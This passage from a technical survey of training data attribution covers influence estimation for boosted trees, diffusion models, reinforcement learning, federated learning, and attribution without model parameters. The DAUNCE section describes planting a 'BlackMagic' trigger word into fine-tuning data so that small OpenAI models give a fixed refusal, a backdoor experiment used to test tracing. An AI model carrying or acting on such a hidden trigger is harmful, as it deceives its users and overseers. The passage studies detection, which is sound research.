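Deleting (1, 2) doesn't move the split, so LeafRefit is exact. The derivative gives only half of the change, because a point in a leaf of two has a leverage of 1/2. Deleting the outlier lets the tree separate the other two points, and the prediction rises to 4. But both methods give the outlier no influence, because they hold the split fixed and it then can't affect the left leaf. The point (1, 2) was a proponent for the fitted line, but it is an opponent here because the tree averages its low value into the prediction.

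Under the same assumption, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, also adapted TracIn into BoostIn and representer points into TREX. They compared eight methods on 22 datasets with four popular implementations of boosting. They removed or relabelled the instances that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how its predictions changed. BoostIn did at least as well as earlier methods and ran more than 10,000 times faster than LeafInfluence. This is good evidence that the idea behind TracIn carries over to trees, although Brophy and colleagues had to derive a new formula for leaf values.

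Exact leave-one-out retraining reliably found the single most influential instance, as it must by definition, but it was poor at finding an influential set. Brophy and colleagues observed that removing one or a few instances often caused small but significant changes in the trees' structure, and that leave-one-out scores had very little correlation with those of any other method. A likely explanation is that each deletion shifts the splits haphazardly, and that these shifts don't add up when many instances are removed together. Methods that hold the splits fixed misestimate the effect of single deletions, but they also leave out this noise.

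### Image generators

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. During training, it learns to predict the noise added to pictures. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over random noise of different strengths. The simplest way to explain a generated picture is to add noise to it and compute the same loss.

Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, note that this makes the gradients depend on the noise drawn, so reliable scores require averaging over many draws. D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK, uses the squared length of the predicted noise instead. This gives more accurate scores, even though it doesn't measure how well the model does on the picture.

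In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) compared methods on CIFAR-10, a 5,000-image subset of it called CIFAR-2, and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They trained three models on each of 64 random halves of each dataset. The table shows linear datamodeling scores for 1,000 generated images.

| Method | Uses the model? | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
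|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the pixels | No | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.044 |
| Cosine of CLIP embeddings | No | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| NDA | No | 0.159 | 0.074 | 0.139 |
| Gradient cosine | Yes | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.039 |
| TracIn | Yes | 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.052 |
| TRAK | Yes | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.070 |
| D-TRAK | Yes | 0.188 | 0.111 | 0.168 |

(CLIP is a separate network that represents images by their content.)

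TracIn had everything it requires here, but it did worse than simply comparing pixels on both CIFAR datasets. This is the clearest case of a method that can be run in a new setting but does not work there. D-TRAK scored between 2.4 and 5 times as high as TRAK, which shows how much the loss affects the results, but no method scored as high as 0.2.

Zhao and colleagues' method, NDA, compares small patches of the generated picture with patches of the training images at several noise levels and adds up the similarities. It does not use the model itself, so its scores are the same for every model trained on the same images. Zhao and colleagues describe the scores as "a principled guess" about influence.

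They also removed the 1,000 top-ranked training images for each of 60 generated pictures, retrained the model, and generated the picture again from the same noise. Removing NDA's choices changed the pictures most in pixel distance, with a median of 8.43 on CIFAR-2, against 7.68 for D-TRAK and 6.68 for CLIP. Removing D-TRAK's choices changed them very slightly more than removing NDA's when measured by CLIP similarity. NDA selects images by their pixels, so the pixel measure may favour it. On CIFAR-2, 1,000 images are also a fifth of the training data, so the test is weak evidence about the order within the ranking.

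A copyright holder may care about only one thing in a picture. For a pencil drawing of the cartoon character Pikachu, TRAK retrieved other pencil drawings. Concept-TRAK explains the difference between two predictions,

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t; c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t; c_-)$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise that the model predicts in the noisy picture $x_t$, $c$ is the prompt "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and $c_-$ is "pencil drawing". It retrieved training images of Pikachu. Park, Lai and colleagues report large gains over earlier methods on several benchmarks, including one that tests retrieval. Retrieving the right character is what a copyright holder wants to see, but an ordinary image search for Pikachu could do it too.

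### Crediting contributors

Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, treat everything from one contributor as a single instance, and explain a property of the model's pictures as a whole, such as their average score from a program that rates beauty. Their method estimates each contributor's Shapley value without training a model on every subset:

1. Choose a random subset of contributors.
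2. Instead of training on their data, generate pictures with the full model, using only prompts that name these contributors, and measure the property.
3. Repeat for several hundred subsets, and fit boosted trees that predict the measurement from the list of contributors.
4. Compute the Shapley values exactly from the trees.

Step 2 assumes that the model would draw in the style of the chosen artists just as well if it had not been trained on the others, so an artist gets no credit if the model learned from their paintings how to draw faces in other artists' styles.

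Lu and colleagues tested the scores by training or fine-tuning models on new subsets containing half the contributors. The contributors were 20 image classes in the first test, 258 painters in the second and 100 fashion brands in the third. The table gives the linear datamodeling scores.

| Method | Image quality (FID), 20 classes | Beauty, 258 painters | Diversity, 100 brands |
|---|---|---|---|
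| Leave-one-out | 0.35 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| D-TRAK | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| SurrogateSHAP | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

(For the painters, the paper's text gives 0.44 instead of 0.39.) D-TRAK was the best method for single pictures, but for the painters its scores were slightly worse than chance. Its gradients come from predicted noise, which has little to do with beauty, and adding up the scores of single pictures ignores how the pictures interact. SurrogateSHAP measures beauty directly. Its higher scores in all three tests suggest that the assumption in step 2 does limited harm, at least for these models.

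In a medical application, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, on photographs of skin lesions from ten hospitals. In the generated pictures, signs of male sex were correlated with signs of melanoma (0.21 between the outputs of two classifiers). Using SurrogateSHAP, they traced most of this correlation to one hospital. When they retrained the model without that hospital's images, the correlation fell to almost zero, which is much stronger evidence than inspection alone would give. Their proposed explanation, however, comes from inspecting the hospital's photographs. Many contained dark body hair, which is more common in male patients and similar in colour to melanoma.

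### Reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, an agent collects its training data as it trains. Each record changes the agent and so affects what it collects next. Hu and Wu (2025) point out in *A Snapshot of Influence* that this breaks existing attribution methods' assumption of a fixed dataset.

Suppose an agent can play two slot machines, one that pays 10 on average and one that always pays 4. It tries each once. The first happens to pay nothing, so the agent plays only the second from then on. If we delete the record of that zero payout and keep all the later records, the agent merely has no estimate of what the first machine pays. If we delete it and let the agent continue from there, the agent will try the first machine again and probably stay with it, earning about 6 more per round.

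Hu and Wu avoid this problem by narrowing the question. They study PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and explain each checkpoint using only the records in the most recent batch, which the agent collected before the update. They also use the scores to filter out records during training, and report that this makes learning more efficient. This result supports using the scores as a filter, but it doesn't show which early experience led to an agent's final habits.

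*RL-IF* (2026) defines influence more broadly, as the effect that leaving out a record has over several rounds of training. Its estimate is made up of an optimisation effect, which acts through the parameter updates, and a sampling effect, which acts through the data the agent collects later. In the slot-machine example, almost all of the influence is a sampling effect, which a score for a single round can't include.

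*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes two methods that use other definitions. One estimates how a stored experience affects later training, and the other measures how the final reward changes when one training sample is removed. A record can matter by one definition and not by another, so scores from different methods aren't interchangeable. The difficulty is specific to agents that collect their own data. The ordinary methods apply when researchers train a model of the environment on a fixed set of recorded actions.

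### Training shared among several parties

In federated learning, several parties train one model without showing each other their data. Each party, such as a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the resulting update to a server, which averages the updates. The server can then score each party by how much its updates improve the shared model, using leave-one-out or Shapley values. The calculation is easy to adapt to this setting, but the scores may decide who gets paid, and a party might manipulate its score because it controls its own part of the training.

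*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* tests what a dishonest party could gain. Ten parties trained image classifiers together, and the one with the lowest Shapley score changed its local training to look more valuable. In nine combinations of dataset and network, that party rose from last place to between second and seventh. Its leave-one-out score also rose in the setting where the researchers checked it. A standard filter for suspicious updates caught the dishonest party less often than random guessing.

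The paper presents this as manipulation that leaves the shared model unharmed, which is roughly but not always true. Changes in accuracy ranged from −4.4 to +7.1 percentage points. Where accuracy rose by 7.1 points, the party may have deserved some of its new credit, because its updates could have been useful. The case with the largest fall is more worrying, because the party climbed from tenth place to seventh while the model got worse.

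## Attribution without access to the model's parameters

People who use a commercial model through a website or programming interface receive only its outputs, unlike the parties in federated learning, who all receive the shared model. They therefore cannot use most gradient methods, which work with any neural network but need its parameters.

A user can learn how an output depends on the input by changing the input and querying the model again, as LIME does. The gradients in attribution formulas describe how the loss depends on the parameters, which a user can't change. The outputs don't determine the gradients either. Suppose one company fits the line $y = \theta x$ and another fits the curve $y = \theta x + \beta x^2$, and both end up with $\theta = 0.533$ and $\beta = 0$. The two models give the same answer to every query, but the gradient of the output is $x$ for the line and $(x, x^2)$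 for the curve. With the line, the gradient dot product between an explained instance at $x = 3$ and a point at $x = 5$ is 2.5 times the one with a point at $x = 2$. With the curve, it is 5.7 times.

All the methods below still assume that the user has the candidate training data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* defends this assumption by arguing that attribution makes no sense without the data. A user without it has a different problem, membership inference, which is working out whether a given item was in the training set. The paper also points to laws such as the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. But a summary doesn't contain the photographs or sentences that a user would need to score. The assumption is most realistic when users supply the data themselves, as they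 do when they fine-tune a company's model.

### Five levels of access

The same paper distinguishes five situations in which someone lacks the trained model, and proposes a substitute for each.

| What the user has | Example | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Type of architecture, answers to queries | GPT-3 | Proxy of the same type, trained on the data and the model's outputs |
| Type of architecture only | A model described in a technical report | Proxy of the same type, trained on the data |
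| Answers to queries only | Suno, a music generator | Proxy of a guessed type, trained on the data and the model's outputs |
| Neither | A bank's internal risk model | Proxy of a guessed type, trained on the data |
| The full design, but too little compute to train it | A large model before training | An untrained network, or a public pretrained one |

A proxy model stands in for the hidden one. The user trains it on the same data, computes its gradients and applies the resulting scores to the hidden model. If the hidden model answers queries, the user can also train the proxy to imitate those answers, which is called distillation. The proxy then minimises

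$$\alpha T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_T^{\text{proxy}} \,\Vert\, p_T^{\text{target}}\right) + (1-\alpha)\, L$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss on the true labels and the KL divergence measures how much the two models' predicted probabilities differ. The temperature $T$ evens out the probabilities, so that the proxy also learns which wrong answers the target considers likely. For image models, the researchers used $\alpha = 0.99$ and $T = 2$.

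They tested the idea with TRAK on three targets: a ResNet-9 that tells cats from dogs, a Music Transformer that generates piano music, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText. They trained each target on 50 random subsets of its data and measured how well the proxy's scores predicted the results. The table shows the linear datamodeling scores.

| Target | Proxy | Parameters relative to target | Trained on the data | With distillation |
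|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| | ResNet-9-Wide | 1.57 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| | ResNet-9-Deep | 2.28 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
| | ResNet-9-Small | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.118 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| | Multilayer perceptron | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.066 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 6 layers | 1 | 0.458 | 0.456 |
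| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 | 0.454 |
| | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 1 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.104 | 0.100 |

Proxies that closely resembled the target worked well even when they differed from it in size. The three-layer Music Transformer kept 98% of the score with half the parameters, and TinyResNet kept 65% with 1.5% of the parameters. The plain convolutional network and the perceptron did much worse, even with access to queries. Distillation brought the proxies' outputs closer to the target's but changed no score by more than 0.03.

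The researchers' own results weaken their conclusion that a user who knows the architecture family can guess the remaining details. Someone who knew only that the hidden model was a residual network could easily have chosen ResNet-18. It belongs to the same family as ResNet-9 and is about as large as ResNet-9-Deep, yet it scored lower than a plain convolutional network. The nine-layer Music Transformer lost more than a third of the score.

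The test also can't show whether distillation helps explain the particular model a user queries, because it compares the proxy's scores with newly trained copies of the target.

### Small proxies for large models

Proxies also appeal to people who have full access to a large model but not enough compute to calculate scores for it. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, computed TRAK scores on ImageNet with residual networks of different widths and tested the scores against the widest network, which had about 100 million parameters. The linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with proxies 1,000 times smaller than the target. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the proxies were more than 1,000 times smaller.

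For language models, they compared the effects of whole datasets by training models of several sizes on ten datasets and checking whether the same datasets gave small and large models a low loss. Results for a model with 57 million parameters agreed closely with those for one with 760 million, although training the smaller model took 175 times less compute. This held even on some tasks where the small model did no better than guessing. Agreement was poor for models with 40 million parameters on two question-answering benchmarks, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Agreement on individual test items, which matters more for explaining a prediction, was high for most of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but lower for SQuAD.

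The proxy's training settings also matter. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on two versions of a web text collection, one with stricter removal of duplicates. A slightly higher learning rate reversed which version produced the better model. They explain this using the change in loss after one training step, which depends on the gradient dot product multiplied by the learning rate and a curvature term multiplied by the learning rate squared, so only the dot product matters when the rate is very low. At such a rate, the small model's ranking of 23 datasets correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from a 1-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset.

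That is useful for choosing training data but less useful for explaining a hidden model, because the company may have used a learning rate at which the curvature term mattered.

### Scores from untrained networks

A user who can't train even a proxy model can compute scores on a randomly initialised network. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* found that TRAK's scores from such networks beat chance, and that averaging them over more networks improved them. Influence functions and TracIn did worse than TRAK but still beat chance, while representer points performed close to chance.

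The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the 60% of WikiText passages that TRAK ranked highest. Selecting passages with scores computed before any fine-tuning worked about as well as using scores computed afterwards, and both beat random selection. However, GPT-2 was already pretrained, so its gradients reflected extensive training on other text.

The theory of very wide networks gives one reason why an untrained network can provide information about influence. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) explains that such networks train like kernel regression, which predicts from the similarities between instances, and that these similarities stay fixed during training. The similarity of two instances is the dot product of their output gradients, so one can compute it before training starts. *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (2023) uses related theory about wide two-layer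 networks to score instances without training a model.

In the model $y = \theta x$, the gradient of the output is $x$ whatever the slope, so the similarities are exactly constant. But influence also depends on the model's error on each training point, which changes with the slope. At $\theta = 0$, the influence function formula gives 1.2 for (1, 2), 4.8 for (2, 4) and 3.6 for the outlier. The first two values are roughly right, but the outlier's has the wrong sign, as it did in TracIn's first pass.

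Some scores measure something trivial if they are computed before the model is trained. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) examined a score based on the length of each training image's gradient, which people had used to decide which CIFAR-10 images to keep. The score worked no better than the length of the image's pixel vector when computed at initialisation. It was more useful when computed after 20 passes through the data.

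All five gradient measures that Hanawa and colleagues tested ranked the training data differently when computed with an untrained network instead of the trained one. Scores from untrained networks could still be informative, because two rankings that are uncorrelated with each other can each have a correlation of 0.2 with the truth.

Scores from an untrained network therefore reflect the data, the labels and the architecture. They may help someone choose training data, but they can't explain why a particular network labelled the microphone "band-aid", because a network of the same design that labelled the photograph correctly would have the same scores.

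### DAUNCE

Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, compare the losses of many slightly different models. If learning from a training instance also helps with the explained instance, models that fit one of them unusually well should tend to fit the other well too. The method has four steps:

1. Start from the trained parameters $\theta_0$ and draw a random subset of the training data.
2. Give each instance in the subset a random number $\xi_i$ between 0 and 1, and continue training to minimise the average of

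$$L(z_i;\theta) - 2\xi_i \nabla L(z_i;\theta_0)^\top(\theta - \theta_0)$$

3. Repeat this $K$ times to get the models $\theta^1, \dots, \theta^K$, and record the loss of each on every training instance and on the explained instance.
4. Take the covariance of the two losses as the influence:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i, z) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(L(z_i;\theta^k) - \bar{L}(z_i)\right)\left(L(z;\theta^k) - \bar{L}(z)\right)$$

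where $\bar{L}$ is the average loss over the $K$ models.

This approximates an influence function. If one ignores the choice of subset and treats the loss as quadratic near $\theta_0$, the perturbed training moves the parameters by

$$\Delta \approx H^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(2\xi_i - 1)\nabla L(z_i;\theta_0)$$

The factors $2\xi_i - 1$ average zero, so the models scatter around $\theta_0$, furthest in directions where the loss is flat. If the average outer product of the gradients, $\nabla L\,\nabla L^\top$, equals the Hessian $H$, as it does on average for a model whose predicted probabilities match the data, then the covariance of the models' displacements $\Delta$ from $\theta_0$ is proportional to $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}$. Each loss changes by about $\nabla L^\top \Delta$, so the covariance of two losses is proportional to $\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$, the usual influence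 function. Pan and colleagues give the random factors a variance of 1 instead of the correct 1/3, but this rescales all the scores equally.

Step 2 uses gradients, which an outsider doesn't have. Pan and colleagues therefore also tried dropping the second term, which leaves ordinary fine-tuning on random subsets. Their proof doesn't account for the choice of subset, but similar reasoning applies because randomly omitting an instance also changes its weight at random.

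The three-point example shows how this version works. Each of the first three rows gives the losses after training on two of the points.

| Omitted point | Loss on (1, 2) | Loss on (2, 4) | Loss on (5, 1.2) | Loss on (3, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.15 | 4.60 | 0.74 | 10.36 |
| (2, 4) | 1.43 | 5.73 | 0.06 | 12.89 |
| (5, 1.2) | 0 | 0 | 38.72 | 0 |
| Covariance with (3, 6) | 5.2 | 20.7 | −148.9 | |
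| Correlation with (3, 6) | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.99 | |

The covariances have the right signs and the right order, and computing them required no access to the model's parameters. Pan and colleagues prefer the correlation because it did slightly better in their tests and keeps instances with very large gradients from dominating. Like gradient cosine, however, the correlation hides differences in the size of the effects.

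On CIFAR-10, DAUNCE with gradients predicted the results of retraining better than TRAK and about as well as EK-FAC. Without gradients, its linear datamodeling score was only slightly lower. These scores are modest: in one comparison, DAUNCE scored 0.130 with correlations and 0.124 with covariances. A curve fitted to its scores for different numbers of models levels off at 0.16, with 10 models reaching just over half of that maximum and 50 reaching nearly all of it. The comparison with TRAK favours DAUNCE, which trained 200 perturbed models, while TRAK was limited to a single model instead of its usual average over several.

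### Fine-tuning access and outputs alone

Pan and colleagues describe two kinds of access as "black-box". In the first, a company lets customers fine-tune a model through an interface without seeing its parameters, so a customer can produce the perturbed models that DAUNCE needs. In the second, a customer receives only outputs and can't change the model. Here, Pan and colleagues keep the model fixed and search, for each random subset, for a separate prompt that lowers the loss on that subset. They then treat each combination of model and prompt as a perturbed model. The derivation from influence functions no longer applies, because the parameters don't change. Both versions also need the interface to return probabilities, since the loss can't be computed from text alone.

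DAUNCE was tested on three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. Each was fine-tuned on 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 of which had the word "BlackMagic" inserted and their answers replaced with a fixed refusal. The test then used 50 perturbed versions of each model, each made with 512 examples. For questions that triggered the refusal, the top-ranked training examples consistently included altered ones.

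This experiment shows that DAUNCE can run on a commercial model. It is weak evidence of accuracy, because the results cover only a handful of randomly chosen queries and include no detection rate, and a text search for "BlackMagic" would have found every altered example. The method traced the refusals to data the researchers had supplied and revealed nothing about OpenAI's own training data, which they didn't have. The CIFAR-10 results without gradients assume fine-tuning access, so the claim that DAUNCE works with outputs alone depends on examples like these.

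Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, tested a simpler method for users who have only output probabilities. It scores a training example by the share of test questions whose correct answer becomes more likely when the example is put in the prompt. When the training examples and test questions were both instructions, these scores had rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.54 with gradient dot products on two language models. When the training data were ordinary questions, questions about documents, or general text, the correlations were between 0.07 and 0.21.

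Jiao and colleagues also trained the models for one step on each example. The effects of that step agreed with the gradient dot products for every kind of data (0.57 to 0.88), so the failure came from using a prompt instead of training. A prompt can also contain text that the model never trained on, so a high score indicates that an example would help the model now, not that the model learned from it.

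### LAVA and scores that ignore the model

Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, leave out the explained model altogether. They wanted to value data before anyone has chosen a model, for instance to set a price. Their method compares the training set with a trusted validation set:

1. Turn every instance into a vector of features.
2. Define the distance between two labelled instances as the distance between their features plus a multiple of the distance between their classes. Two classes are far apart if one would have to move the features of one class a long way to match those of the other.
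3. Find the cheapest way to move the whole training set onto the validation set, where the cost is weight times distance. This is an optimal transport problem.
4. Compute how fast the total cost would rise if instance $i$ received more weight and the others correspondingly less:

$$f_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} f_j$$

The numbers $f_i$ are a by-product of solving step 3. An instance that raises the cost gets a low value.

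Just and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions don't change too abruptly with the input, its validation loss is at most its training loss plus a multiple of the total cost and an error term. In practice, the values are also useful for finding bad data. When the researchers added strong noise to 12,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, all the noisy images were among the 15,000 with the lowest values. When they moved deer into the "truck" class, 94% of the first 500 images flagged were deer. The share was only about 46% for cats moved into the "dog" class, where they look much more like the images around them.

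LAVA isn't entirely model-free, because the features in step 1 came from a network that the researchers trained on 10,000 validation images. But its values don't depend on which model a user wants to explain, so, like scores from an untrained network, they can't show why one network made a mistake that another avoided. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* raises this objection, which is decisive if the aim is to explain a particular model. LAVA also computes its values for a whole validation set. If that set contained only the microphone photograph, all the training data would have to move to one point, and the method would just rank images by their distance from it.

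Despite this objection, such scores can predict well. The patch comparison that Zhao and colleagues developed for image generators also ignores the model, and it predicted the results of retraining better than TRAK did. A score of this kind can capture what models trained on the same data have in common. But it may be a poor substitute for gradient-based scores in language models, because the two kinds of score agreed little in Schoenegger and Roth's comparison. They did not compare either kind with retraining, so their result doesn't show which is more accurate.
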